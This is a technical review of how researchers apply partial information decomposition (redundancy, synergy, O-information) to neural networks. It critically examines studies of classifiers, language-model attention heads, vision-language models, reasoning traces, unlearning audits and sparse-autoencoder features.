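Even with perfect estimates, a real layer has too many atoms for a full decomposition. Riedl and Rosas list several substitutes, including decomposing small groups and calculating a single summary of the whole system.

A researcher can decompose only pairs of units and average the results over every pair. A layer of 4,096 neurons has about 8.4 million pairs, which is large but feasible. This method misses any synergy that needs three or more units. If Y is the XOR of three fair coins, no pair of coins carries any information about Y, so all the pairwise atoms are zero. The method also counts the same redundancy repeatedly, since ten copies of one bit form 45 pairs with 1 bit of redundancy each.

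**O-information** measures the balance between redundancy and synergy in a set of n variables without choosing a target:

Ω = (n − 2) H(X₁,…,Xₙ) + Σⱼ [H(Xⱼ) − H(all variables except Xⱼ)].

Ω is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy does. For three copies of a fair bit, Ω = 1 + 3(1 − 1) = 1. For two fair coins and their XOR, Ω = 2 + 3(1 − 2) = −1. Ω can be zero either because there are no interactions or because redundancy and synergy cancel.

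Computing O-information requires the entropy of the whole system, so it is also hard to estimate for many neurons. Suppose 50 neurons are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The true O-information is zero. In a sample of 1,000 inputs, all the activation patterns will almost certainly be different, so estimating their probabilities by counting gives a joint entropy of about 10 bits instead of 50. The estimated O-information is then about +30 bits, which suggests strong redundancy among unrelated neurons.

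#### Shannon invariants

*Shannon invariants* (Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) shows how to average two numbers over all the atoms without calculating any single atom. An atom's *degree of redundancy* is the number of units that each provide its information on their own. Its *degree of vulnerability* is the number of units whose loss would make the information unavailable.

| Atom | Degree of redundancy | Degree of vulnerability |
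|---|---|---|
| {1}{2} | 2 | 0 |
| {1} | 1 | 1 |
| {12} | 0 | 2 |
| {3}{12} | 1 | 0 |
| {12}{13}{23} | 0 | 0 |

The averages, weighted by each atom's share of the total information, are

r̄ = Σⱼ I(Xⱼ;Y) / I(X₁,…,Xₙ;Y)

v̄ = Σⱼ I(Xⱼ;Y | all other units) / I(X₁,…,Xₙ;Y).

The first formula works because adding up the information from each unit alone counts each atom once for every unit that provides it. Neither formula needs a redundancy measure, so researchers who disagree about the atoms can still agree on the averages. The number of entropies to calculate also grows only linearly with the number of units.

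For two copies of a bit, r̄ is 2 and v̄ is 0. For an XOR pair, r̄ is 0 and v̄ is 2. For the AND gate, r̄ is 0.77 and v̄ is 1.23. If no atom is negative, an r̄ below 1 means there is some synergy, and an r̄ above 1 means there is some redundancy. To show that most of the information is redundant, r̄ must be above (n + 1)/2, which is 3 for five neurons.

The averages can't distinguish James and Crutchfield's dyadic and triadic systems, because the two have the same entropies. Both systems have r̄ = 1, v̄ = 1 and zero O-information.

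Gutknecht and colleagues tested the averages on ten small networks that classified handwritten digits. The last three hidden layers had five neurons each, and each neuron had eight possible activation levels. The degree of redundancy about the label rose sharply during the first pass through the training data and was higher in later layers. The degree of vulnerability fell during training and was lower in later layers. They suggest that later layers keep less information overall, which leaves room to encode the remaining information redundantly, and that this may make the network less sensitive to small changes in its input.

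Gutknecht and colleagues also trained autoencoders to reconstruct images of faces through a narrow middle layer, with the image as the target. When this layer had between 12 and 20 neurons, narrower layers had less redundancy and more vulnerability. With 128 neurons, the vulnerability was zero in every layer, probably because the remaining neurons could still identify every image after any one was lost. The zero values therefore give little information about how the network encodes faces. The degree of redundancy is also hard to compare between layers of different widths, because it is a sum over neurons. They avoided this problem by comparing encoder and decoder layers of the same size, and found more redundancy in the decoder.

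These results have no sampling error because Gutknecht and colleagues treated the training images as the whole population and calculated the probabilities exactly. The results therefore describe how the networks encode those images and could differ for new ones.

### Checks to look for

A shuffled control gives each input's activations the label of another input. This removes any real relationship, so any information still estimated is error. McAllester and Stratos estimated that pairs of related news articles share about 120 bits. When they shuffled the pairs, the estimate fell to −2.4 bits. Mutual information cannot be negative, but an error of this size is small next to 120 bits.

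Shuffling one unit's activations only among inputs with the same label helps in estimating synergy. This preserves each unit's relation to the label but removes any coordination between the units. In the XOR example, the pair's information about the label falls from 1 bit to 0.

If an estimate rises with the number of bins, the extra bins may have revealed finer information or only increased the bias. Repeating the shuffled control for each number of bins helps distinguish the two. Abdelaleem and colleagues split their data into two parts, then three, and so on up to ten, and estimate the information in each part. If the estimates change steadily with the size of the parts, they extrapolate to an infinite sample. Otherwise, they recommend reporting that the estimation failed.

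Synthetic data with known mutual information can reveal errors that a shuffled control misses. An estimator can pass the shuffled control and still fail when the mutual information is high, as InfoNCE does above its ceiling. Butakov and colleagues generate Gaussian variables with a chosen mutual information, then transform each one with a smooth, reversible function, which makes the data more complicated without changing the mutual information. The test is most useful when the synthetic data have about as many dimensions, samples and bits of mutual information as the real activations. To test an estimator of an information decomposition, the synthetic data should also include known interactions, such as noisy copies and noisy XOR pairs, because the estimator can get the total information right and still divide it wrongly.

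## What have redundancy and synergy shown about trained networks?

Researchers have applied partial information decomposition to digit classifiers with five neurons in a layer and to language models with billions of weights. In the small classifiers, an observer needed fewer neurons to learn about the label as training went on. In the language models, attention heads in the middle layers ranked as more synergistic than heads elsewhere, and damaging them harmed the models more than damaging other heads did. The claim about language models is much more ambitious and depends heavily on how the researchers recorded the heads' activity and defined redundancy.

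### How many neurons hold a piece of label information?

Earlier studies had decomposed the information provided by pairs of neurons. Ehrlich and colleagues treated every neuron in a layer as a separate source, so they could also find information that only three or more neurons provide together. Their main network classified handwritten digits and had three hidden layers of five neurons each. The target was the correct digit, and the redundancy measure was shared exclusions. Each neuron had eight activation levels, and the researchers counted how often each combination occurred across the whole training set, so the results for those images have no sampling error. They trained 20 networks, which on average classified 99.9% of the training images and 95.1% of the test images correctly.

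Representational complexity is the average number of neurons an observer has to see to get a piece of information about the label. It fell during training and from each of the three layers to the next, approaching 1, the value for an output layer with one neuron per digit. When the output layer instead used a binary code, which has a complexity of 1.46, the complexity of the hidden layers still fell below 1.46 after a brief rise.

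The results were similar in ten networks that classified the CIFAR-10 photographs. Complexity in the two five-neuron layers stayed level for about ten passes through the data, then fell to almost 1. These networks classified 99.9% of the training images correctly but only 68.9% of the test images, so a simple code for the training labels doesn't guarantee good performance on new images.

The exact value of the average complexity depends on the redundancy measure. Suppose two neurons each hold one of two independent bits, and the target is the pair. The average complexity is 1 with Bertschinger and colleagues' measure, 1.21 with shared exclusions and 1.5 with I_min. For the XOR of two binary neurons, shared exclusions gives negative redundancy and a complexity of 1.42, even though an observer learns nothing from either neuron alone. The number of levels also matters, as Ehrlich and colleagues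 report 1.89 for an XOR of two neurons with eight levels each.

The downward trend is better supported than the exact values. Gutknecht and colleagues' averages, which need no redundancy measure, showed rising redundancy and falling vulnerability in digit classifiers with layers of the same size. Reing and colleagues' alternative complexity measure uses the average fall in uncertainty when an observer sees one more neuron. It gave weaker support because it decreased only early in training and showed no consistent order across layers. However, this measure counts some unique information as if it required two neurons. It gives 1.5 for the two independent bits above because the second neuron adds as much as the first.

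For wider layers, Ehrlich and colleagues merged neurons into groups. If each group contains d neurons, the layer's true complexity lies between the complexity of the groups and d times that value. They merged a ten-neuron layer into five pairs, so the two bounds differed by a factor of two, and again found that complexity fell during training. With 4,096 neurons merged into five groups, the upper bound would be about 800 times the lower one.

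They also trained networks on digits with random labels, which a network can only memorise. Complexity peaked after about 200 passes, as accuracy rose. It then fell on the training images but stayed much higher on the test images, and they suggest that this gap could help researchers study overfitting. The test result is hard to interpret because random labels on new images are unrelated to the network's activations. Any information there comes from chance patterns in the sample, which are more likely because five neurons with eight levels each have 32,768 possible combinations.

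### A synergistic core in language models

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) looked for large-scale patterns of synergy in open models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, following a method that Luppi and colleagues (2022) had used on recordings of the human brain. They also cite Proca and colleagues (2024), who linked synergy to combining several kinds of input and learning several tasks.

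They gave each model 60 prompts, from correcting a sentence to writing a dialogue, and recorded its attention heads while it generated 100 tokens in reply. At each token, they reduced a head's output vector v to one number, its length or *norm*:

‖v‖ = √(v₁² + v₂² + … + v_d²).

For DeepSeek V2 Lite, they recorded experts instead of heads. Experts are alternative MLPs, and the model selects a few of them for each token.

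For every pair of heads, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues then took the two norms at one token as the sources and the same two norms at the next token as the target. Ordinary PID has a single target, so they used *integrated information decomposition* (ΦID), which also divides the target into parts. Information can be redundant, unique to the first head, unique to the second, or synergistic at one token, and can take any of these four forms at the next, which gives 16 atoms. They used only two of these, measuring synergy as the information that is synergistic at both tokens and redundancy as the information that is redundant at both.

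Next, they averaged each head's synergy and redundancy over all its pairs, ranked the heads on each measure, and scored each head by its synergy rank minus its redundancy rank. In every model they show, the average score was highest in the middle layers. They call the high-scoring heads the *synergistic core*.

These scores are relative, averaging zero in any model because both rankings contain the same heads. Some heads would therefore rank as highly synergistic even if every pair had far more redundancy than synergy. A head can also score well without having much synergy. Among 100 heads ranked from lowest to highest, one that is 60th for synergy and 1st for redundancy scores 59, while one that is 90th for synergy and 40th for redundancy scores 50.

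Repeating the analysis at successive stages of training in Pythia-1B tested whether the pattern comes from the architecture alone. The earliest versions showed no clear pattern, and the peak in the middle layers emerged gradually. This is good evidence that training produces the pattern in that model. But many things change as a network learns, so the result doesn't show that the pattern makes the model more capable.

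They also treated the pairwise values as connections between heads in a network. The synergy networks had short routes between heads, while the redundancy networks had separate clusters. Luppi and colleagues had found the same contrast in the brain.

#### What the norm leaves out

A vector's norm does not depend on its direction. If a head writes (3, 4) for a singular subject and (−3, −4) for a plural one, its output distinguishes the two perfectly, but the norm is 5 in both cases and carries no information about grammatical number. Two heads could exchange a great deal of information in this way without any of it appearing in the analysis.

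The norm can also change for reasons unrelated to the content of the output. A head's output is a weighted average of vectors from different positions, and averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter one. For example, the norm is 1 if a head attends only to a position with the vector (1, 0), but falls to 0.71 if it attends equally to that position and one with the vector (0, 1). So the recordings partly measure how widely a head spreads its attention. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also measured the norm before applying the matrix that converts a head's output into its contribution to the residual stream, and that matrix can enlarge some directions and shrink others.

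They acknowledge that the norm is a simplification and that they left out the MLPs in every model except DeepSeek, where they analysed experts. Their results may still describe how strongly heads respond together, but they are little evidence of which features the heads represent.

#### Damaging and training the core

In the first intervention, they removed heads one after another, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. They gave the original and altered models the same text, written by the original, so that an early difference could not build up over the response. In all four models, removing heads in this order changed the predictions more than removing them in random order.

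They then added random noise to the weights of the 25% of heads with the highest scores and tested the models on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell more than when they damaged random heads, and it fell least when they damaged the most redundant heads. The last result fits the idea that redundant heads have backups. It is also somewhat surprising, because the redundant heads are mostly in the early and late layers, and a study they cite found that early layers contribute more to a model's function than middle ones.

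These experiments show that the scores help identify heads that matter, but not that the heads matter because of synergy. Most high-scoring heads are in the same part of the network, and removing heads from neighbouring layers may do more damage than removing the same number from across the model. A better control would remove lower-scoring heads from the same layers.

A further experiment trained only half the attention heads of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at a time. With reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, training the most synergistic half gave higher accuracy than training a random half or the most redundant half. The differences were about 1.4 and 5.0 times the typical spread between runs, measured by Hedges' g, an effect size that corrects for small samples. Because that spread may be small, these large effect sizes don't show how many more problems the model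 solved. Each condition had five runs, and each run's result came from its best checkpoint.

When the model learned from worked solutions instead, the choice of heads made no significant difference. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that this kind of training encourages memorisation, which can happen anywhere in the network, whereas reinforcement learning encourages generalisation. Their experiments don't test this explanation separately and cover only one small model and one subject.

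#### Two unrelated heads can count as synergistic

The paper's redundancy measure is Williams and Beer's I_min, which assigns redundancy and synergy even to independent units, as in the copy example. This problem is worse in ΦID.

Suppose the norms of two heads are independent fair bits, and each stays the same from one token to the next. Then each norm predicts only its own next value. The table gives the 16 atoms in bits. Its rows show the form of the information at the first token, and its columns show the form at the next token.

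| | Redundant | Unique to head 1 | Unique to head 2 | Synergistic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unique to head 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Unique to head 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Synergistic | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The nine entries that don't involve synergy describe what each head predicts on its own, which is 1 bit about its own future and nothing about the other head's. The row totals are the I_min atoms with the two present norms as sources and the joint future as the target. The column totals are the same atoms with past and future exchanged. Subtracting the nine known entries from these totals gives the remaining entries.

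The heads therefore have 2 bits of persistent synergy and no persistent redundancy, although they never interact. With Bertschinger and colleagues' measure, the totals would be 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the persistent synergy would be zero.

A head could therefore score highly because its norm is steady over time and unrelated to the norms of other heads. If so, the middle layers might contain heads that work independently, which is almost the opposite of integrating information. The finding needs checking with another redundancy measure, though this example doesn't prove that the reported core is an artefact, since real heads are neither perfectly steady nor fully independent.

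Another, less demanding test would pair one head's recording on one prompt with another head's recording on a different prompt. The two heads can't have interacted across prompts, so any remaining synergy would show how much of the score doesn't come from interaction.

### How vision-language models combine an image with a question

Xiu and colleagues used the BATCH estimator to decompose the information that an image and a multiple-choice question carry about a model's answer. They studied 26 models from 11 families, with 0.5 billion to 90 billion weights. They focused on synergy and information unique to the text because redundancy and information unique to the image were small throughout.

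Synergy was higher on MMBench, which tests general visual reasoning, and POPE, which tests whether models report objects that aren't in the image. It was lower on Reefknot, whose questions are about how objects relate to each other, and PMC-VQA, whose questions are medical. The table gives rank correlations across the 26 models, where 1 means the models rank in the same order on both quantities.

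| Dataset | Synergy and accuracy | Text-only information and accuracy | Synergy and accuracy lost without the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| POPE | 0.74 | −0.01 | 0.74 |
| Reefknot | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The last column shows how far accuracy fell when the image was removed. Models with more synergy lost more accuracy, especially on the first two datasets.

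The answer format makes this relationship less surprising. The model answers with the letter of an option, and an image without the question doesn't show which letter is right. The image alone therefore carries almost no information about the answer, so the redundant information and the information unique to the image must both be small. Any contribution from the image has to count as synergy, however the model processes it. Synergy here is close to the conditional mutual information between image and answer given the text, and models that depend more on the image in this sense naturally lose more when it is removed.

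The advantage is that the choice among measures without negative atoms hardly matters, because the basic equations allow only a narrow range of redundancy.

The InternVL and Qwen families consistently had relatively high synergy, while the Gemma 3 and Cambrian families relied more on the text. On MMBench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had 1.11 bits of synergy and Gemma3-4B had 0.17. These figures barely changed when Xiu and colleagues summarised the inputs differently or changed the threshold for treating an answer as a guess.

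On the first two datasets, larger models within a family often had both higher accuracy and more synergy, but not always. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL was 1.3 points more accurate than the 3-billion-parameter version, but its share of synergy was 6.3 points lower.

Estimates for single examples are harder to trust. One multiple-choice question asks for the name of a US state shown on a map. Gemma3-4B preferred Vermont when given only the text, and correctly chose Massachusetts when also given the map. The estimate assigned this correction no synergy. We would expect synergy here, because the text alone led the model to the wrong answer and the map alone doesn't show which letter stands for Massachusetts.

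To follow information through the layers, Xiu and colleagues applied each model's final readout to its intermediate activations. Synergy usually appeared in the middle-to-late layers, declined a little, then rose sharply at the last layer. Information unique to the text built up until the second-to-last layer and then fell. This method detects only what the final readout can extract, so an earlier layer might already have combined the image and text in a form that the readout can't use. They left two models out of the layer comparison because the method gave no meaningful predictions at those models' intermediate layers.

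In a repeat of LLaVA-1.5's two-stage training, synergy stayed low during the first stage, which trains only the part that converts image data for the language model. It rose in the second stage, when the language model itself learned to follow instructions about images.

### Repetition in written reasoning

*Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) applies the decomposition to the text that a model writes before its final answer. The two sources are the current reasoning step and all the text before it, and the target is the final answer. A separate language model converts each into a vector, so the analysis does not use the activations of the model that did the reasoning.

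They score how repetitive a step is with

R − η max(U, S),

where U is the information unique to the current step, and η is a constant of at least 1. If a step only repeats earlier material that bears on the answer, U and S are zero, so the score is positive. Before applying this to real reasoning, they tested the decomposition on a simple problem with steps 3x and 2y and the answer 3x + 2y. As they introduced more errors into one step, the synergy and the unique information of that step fell, as expected.

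On a dataset whose steps were already labeled for redundancy, the score identified redundant steps with 61.9% accuracy. A measure of text similarity between steps reached 51.6%, and a measure based on ordinary information gain reached 48.4%.

A single reasoning text isn't enough to estimate probabilities, so Halder and colleagues had another model rewrite each problem up to 50 times with different numbers. They sorted the steps, the earlier text and the answers into ten clusters each, which allows 1,000 combinations. Even if the clusters were equally common and unrelated, 50 samples would give about 2.8 bits of apparent joint information on average, out of a possible 3.3.

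On one problem, doubling the number of clusters from 10 to 20 raised the synergy between the fourth step and the earlier text from 0.12 to 0.34 bits. At each step, the same atom was largest with both numbers of clusters, so the broad classification was more stable than the values.

The number of steps with positive scores in a text correlated strongly with the text's length, at 0.95, 0.91 and 0.73 for three models on school mathematics problems. But a text with more steps has more chances to include repetitive ones, so the share of steps with positive scores would be a better test of whether long reasoning is more repetitive.

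Training a model on reasoning texts with lower counts led to shorter answers with similar accuracy. Such texts tend to be shorter, so selecting them by length might have worked as well.

### Information left after unlearning

*Unlearning* methods change a trained model so that it behaves as though it had never seen certain data. A model may stop repeating the data while its activations still reveal which texts it was supposed to forget. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) measured this by comparing each model before and after unlearning.

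Their sources are the final-layer activations of the two versions on the same text, and the target is whether the text belongs to the data to be forgotten. They define redundancy with readers, as V-information does. Two logistic readers, one for each version, learn to predict the target while giving the same predictions as each other. If their average log loss is L, then

R = H(Y) − L.

In practice, the training penalises disagreement but still allows it. Goel and colleagues call R *residual knowledge*, and the information unique to the original version *unlearned knowledge*. The table gives their results for a Llama model with 8 billion weights that had learned facts about fictitious authors. Forget quality measures how closely the model's outputs match those of a model that was never trained on the data. The last column is the sum of residual and unlearned knowledge.

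| Unlearning method | Forget quality | Residual (bits) | Unlearned (bits) | Sum (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Retraining without the data | 1.00 | 0.002 | – | – |

The retrained model serves as a control. It processes the same texts, so its near-zero residual shows that the readers weren't just recognising the texts by their subject matter. The residual also reveals a difference that forget quality barely registers, since SimNPO left nearly twice as much information as RMU but has almost the same forget quality.

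The estimates of unlearned knowledge are less reliable. The last column is a sum that, by the basic equations, equals the information the original model has about the target. It should be the same in every row because the original model is the same, but it ranges from 0.63 to 0.89 bits. RMU appears to have removed 0.81 bits, which is more than the original model had according to the gradient-ascent row. The sums for the Gemma and Qwen models vary by similar amounts.

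Goel and colleagues point out that the estimated redundancy is a lower bound, so a high value suggests that information remains, but information may also remain when the value is low. They also tested whether the residual helps to predict the success of attacks that restore forgotten data. The residual correlated with the attacks' success at between 0.45 and 0.71. In every comparison, this correlation was higher than that of a standard test for whether a model saw a text in training.

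It isn't clear how much the decomposition adds here. An attacker who has only the unlearned model can use whatever information its activations contain, whether or not the original model had it, so measuring the V-information of the unlearned model alone would answer most of the privacy question.

### Are these results about the same thing?

| Study | Sources | Target | Redundancy measure |
|---|---|---|---|
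| Ehrlich and colleagues | Five neurons in a layer | Correct label | Shared exclusions |
| Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues | Norms of two heads | The same norms at the next token | I_min |
| Xiu and colleagues | Image and text | Model's answer | Bertschinger and colleagues |
| Halder and colleagues | Current and earlier reasoning | Final answer | Bertschinger and colleagues |
| Goel and colleagues | Activations before and after unlearning | Whether the text was to be forgotten | Agreement between readers |

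Only the first two studies decompose information among units inside one network, and they measure different things. Ehrlich and colleagues measured how neurons represent a label, while Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues measured how well heads' activity predicts their own later activity. Two heads could be redundant in predicting their next norms while carrying different information about the text.

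Apparent agreements and conflicts between the studies can therefore be misleading. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found that synergy peaks in the middle layers, while Xiu and colleagues found that it peaks at the last layer. Both could be right, since attention heads might interact most in the middle of a network while the combined effect of image and text on the answer becomes readable only at the end. Similarly, the low complexity of late layers in small classifiers doesn't confirm that late layers of language models are redundant, because a complexity of 1 is equally compatible with unique information.

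Pairwise results are difficult to extend to larger groups because measuring only two heads, like measuring any small sample of units, can overstate synergy or miss it. In the language-model study, the target also differs for each pair, so the synergies of different pairs can't be added into one total. A head with high average synergy tends to form synergistic pairs, but the average doesn't identify a group of heads that compute something together.

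Ehrlich and colleagues' complexity measure can help show when analyzing pairs is enough. In their classifiers, complexity was high early in training, when groups of neurons carried much of the information, so an analysis of pairs would have missed part of it. If language models develop similarly, pairwise synergy is least informative in the earliest versions of a model, which served as the untrained control for the synergistic core.

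## Do the measures find the units, or only score units already chosen?

In every study of redundancy and synergy described so far, the researchers first picked the sources, such as five neurons or a pair of attention heads. Partial information decomposition (PID) has no step for picking them. Choosing different units can turn synergy into redundancy, even though the layer as a whole carries the same information.

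### One layer, three sets of units

The earlier example of two rotated neurons shows the effect. Let A and B be independent features, each equally likely to be 1 or −1 and each represented by its own neuron. Apart from a change of scale, a 45-degree rotation gives neurons with values A + B and A − B. With minimum mutual information (MMI) as the redundancy measure, the bit about A, which was unique to the first neuron, becomes half redundant and half synergistic. Each rotated neuron reveals A only when its value isn't 0, which is half the time. The two together always reveal A because their values add up to 2A.

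The change is more drastic if the target is the product AB, which is 1 when A and B agree and −1 when they differ. The table adds a third pair of units, which hold A and AB. This pair also determines both features, since multiplying A by AB gives B.

| The two units hold | Redundant | Unique | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A + B and A − B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and AB | 0 | 1 | 0 |

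Changing the redundancy measure wouldn't help, because the basic equations fix every entry in this table as long as no atom is negative.

Small rotations can also have large effects. If we rotate the original neurons by one degree, the first holds about 0.9998A + 0.0175B, which takes a different value for each of the four combinations of A and B. The same is true of the second neuron. At full precision, each neuron alone determines A, so the whole bit becomes redundant. A little noise would hide the small differences and make most of the bit unique to the first neuron again. The atoms therefore depend jointly on the resolution and the axes.

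Re-encoding invariance means that reversibly relabelling a unit's values leaves the atoms unchanged. It covers replacing A with 5A + 3 in the first neuron, but not a rotation, which computes each new unit from both old ones. If we also required the atoms to stay the same under any reversible mixing of the units, all three rows of the table would have to be identical, and the measure could no longer distinguish redundancy from synergy. PID is meant to make that distinction, so its results have to depend on the choice of units.

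The axes of a transformer's residual stream can be arbitrary. If the normalisation treats all directions alike, we can rotate everything the components write to the stream, and rotate the weights that read from it to match, without changing the network's output. Two networks with identical behaviour can therefore have different amounts of synergy between the coordinates of their residual streams. Neurons inside an MLP are better candidates for units because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately.

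#### What this means for polysemantic neurons

The neurons that hold A + B and A − B are polysemantic, since each responds to both features. But A has its own direction, at right angles to B's, and reading that direction gives the whole bit. A researcher who found half a bit of redundancy and half a bit of synergy about A might infer that the network has a partial backup of A and a joint code for the rest. This is a fair description of the neurons, because an observer who loses one of them still has half a bit about A, but it is misleading about how the network stores A.

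Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues describe one mechanism in which random starting weights draw several features towards the same neuron, and regularisation or noise keeps them there. Some of the synergy measured between neurons may therefore come from features that don't line up with the neurons.

### Choosing the units first

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis. They think researchers tend to assume that a phenomenon is organised at whatever level their method gave promising results. They suggest checking neighbouring levels, for example by testing whether a computation survives in the rest of the population without a neuron that responds selectively. In recordings from the prefrontal cortex, task variables could still be decoded after the selective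 neurons were excluded. But they also cite image networks in which changing single interpretable neurons did change behaviour, so neurons are sometimes the right unit.

An attention head's output is a list of numbers. If we enter the whole list as one source, rotating the axes inside the head only relabels that source, so by re-encoding invariance the decomposition stays the same. This advantage extends to any larger unit, up to a whole layer. However, the decomposition no longer distinguishes features inside the unit, and it is harder to estimate when the list of numbers is long.

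The third option is to train a sparse autoencoder and use its latents. This method is at least meant to find units that correspond to features, and it has led to an information-theoretic count of features.

### Counting features by entropy

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measure how evenly a layer's activity is spread over the latents. They add up each latent's activation over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives its share pᵢ. The effective number of features is

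F = e^H(p), where H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

and the amount of superposition is ψ = F/N, where N is the number of neurons. Four latents with equal shares give F = 4. If one has 70% of the activation and the others 10% each, F is about 2.6. In a layer of two neurons, ψ would be 2 in the first case and 1.3 in the second. They count a layer as having superposition when ψ is above 1.

Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, citing Shannon's source coding theorem. That theorem is about the number of bits needed to name one symbol at a time, so the claim about neurons doesn't follow from it. The entropy behind F also isn't the entropy of the activations, so two latents that always fire together get the same F as two that never do, although one latent would be enough in the first case. Bereska and colleagues acknowledge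 that the count assumes features contribute independently, and that redundancy and synergy between features violate this assumption.

The main test used 100 toy models that compressed 20 features into 5 neurons. The features ranged from almost always present to almost always absent. An autoencoder with 40 latents received only the activations. The resulting values of ψ correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated from the toy models' weights. An older measure based on the size of the weights failed on the autoencoder, giving values between 0.1 and 0.7 where 1 to 4 was expected.

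A second test varied the number of latents, from half the number of neurons to 16 times as many. The count levelled off when the autoencoder's sparsity penalty was 0.1 or more, but with a penalty of 0.01 it kept growing, as single features split into several latents. Bereska and colleagues conclude that counts can be meaningfully compared only between networks analysed with the same settings. Even then, the penalty has less influence when activations are large, so a network with larger activations could get a higher count without having more features, unless the researcher rescales the activations first.

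Used comparatively, the measure gave some interesting results:

- Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, reduced the count by up to half. The suggested explanation is that each feature then occupies several neurons, which leaves room for fewer features.
- In small transformers that reverse or sort a sequence, ψ rose to about 1 as the researchers reduced the number of dimensions. Further reductions destroyed the network's accuracy instead of pushing ψ above 1, probably because the features in these tasks are rarely absent.
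- A network learning addition modulo 53 first memorised its training examples and much later began to generalise, a pattern known as grokking. The count fell sharply at the moment of generalisation. This was a single training run.
- Adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to fool the network, raised the count in wide networks with easy tasks and lowered it in narrow networks with hard ones. This contradicts a simple theory that superposition is what makes networks easy to fool.

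The paper's text gives 5,600 effective features for the second MLP of Pythia-70M, a small language model, while a figure caption gives about 10,000. Both numbers are far above the 512 dimensions of that MLP's output. But they come from an autoencoder with 32,768 latents, and a different autoencoder might have given a different count.

### Do autoencoders agree on the units?

Autoencoders trained on the same layer often learn different latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With 131,000 latents on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. They conclude that the features an autoencoder learns are a useful way to divide up activation space but shouldn't be taken as a complete list of the features the model uses.

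Shi and colleagues report a more favourable result from Leask and colleagues (2025), who found that 94% of the latents in one dictionary of 3,072 had a close match in another. The dictionaries were much smaller than Paulo and Belrose's, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Leask and colleagues also trained a second autoencoder on the directions that a larger dictionary had learned. It explained about 55% of the variance in those directions by rebuilding each one from roughly four simpler directions, which suggests that many latents are not basic units.

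The training objective is part of the problem. Makelov and colleagues (2025) describe a case where the data came from two round clusters in 100 dimensions, so there were two features to find. A randomly built dictionary with 1,000 latents still scored better on reconstruction and sparsity combined than the best dictionary with two latents. Having many latents is therefore weak evidence that there are many features.

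Another problem is *absorption*, in which a latent for a general concept does not fire when a more specific one does. Suppose 10% of inputs mention a city and 2% mention Paris. The natural dictionary has one latent for cities and one for Paris, and both fire on the Paris inputs. Alternatively, the Paris latent can include the city direction, and the city latent can fire only for other cities. The reconstruction is equally good, but the average total activation falls from 0.12 to 0.10, which lowers the sparsity penalty. Shi and colleagues present this argument, which comes from Chanin and colleagues (2025), and note that it shows a lower penalty within one family of solutions but does not prove that the best solution must involve absorption.

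Absorption also changes the information atoms. With the natural dictionary, the city latent alone carries all 0.469 bits about whether an input mentions a city, and there is no synergy. With the alternative dictionary, the city latent carries only 0.330 bits, because it misses Paris. MMI then gives 0.139 bits of synergy, and any measure without negative atoms gives at least 0.070. The network is the same in both cases. A researcher could report that the two latents work together to represent cities, even though the autoencoder's penalty had split one feature between them.

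*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution. They estimated how reliably each latent reappears in independent training runs. The stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while the unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text. But the unstable latents fell within low-dimensional subspaces that reappeared from run to run, though the axes within a subspace differed between runs.

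If so, we could treat each subspace as one unit. Any measure that is invariant to re-encoding would then give the same atoms for two runs with different axes within a subspace. But we would still have to decide which latents belong together, and a decomposition of whole subspaces can't identify the individual features inside them.

### Information decomposition as a common framework

Riedl and Rosas make the most ambitious case for PID despite these difficulties. They observe that AI researchers use "synergy" and "emergence" to describe attention heads that interact, groups of AI agents that outperform single agents, and people who do better with an AI than either does alone. Without a shared criterion, claims of synergy or emergence can't be compared or properly disputed. They propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system's parts carry synergistic information about task-relevant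 outcomes.

They think each field can keep its existing measures alongside PID, because each measure captures part of the same decomposition, and knowing which part makes results comparable. They also expect the framework to suggest predictions that no single field would make, such as that grokking is a switch from redundancy to synergy. They propose testing this by checking whether O-information turns from positive to negative when the network begins to generalise. Bereska and colleagues found that the number of effective features drops sharply at that moment, but this neither confirms nor refutes the prediction, because their count doesn't measure interactions.

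Riedl and Rosas concede that the theory doesn't supply the parts, the target, the timescale or the redundancy measure. They write that a part of a language model could be a neuron, an attention head, an expert or a layer. They ask researchers to choose on theoretical grounds, explain the choice, and report at least one alternative set of parts.

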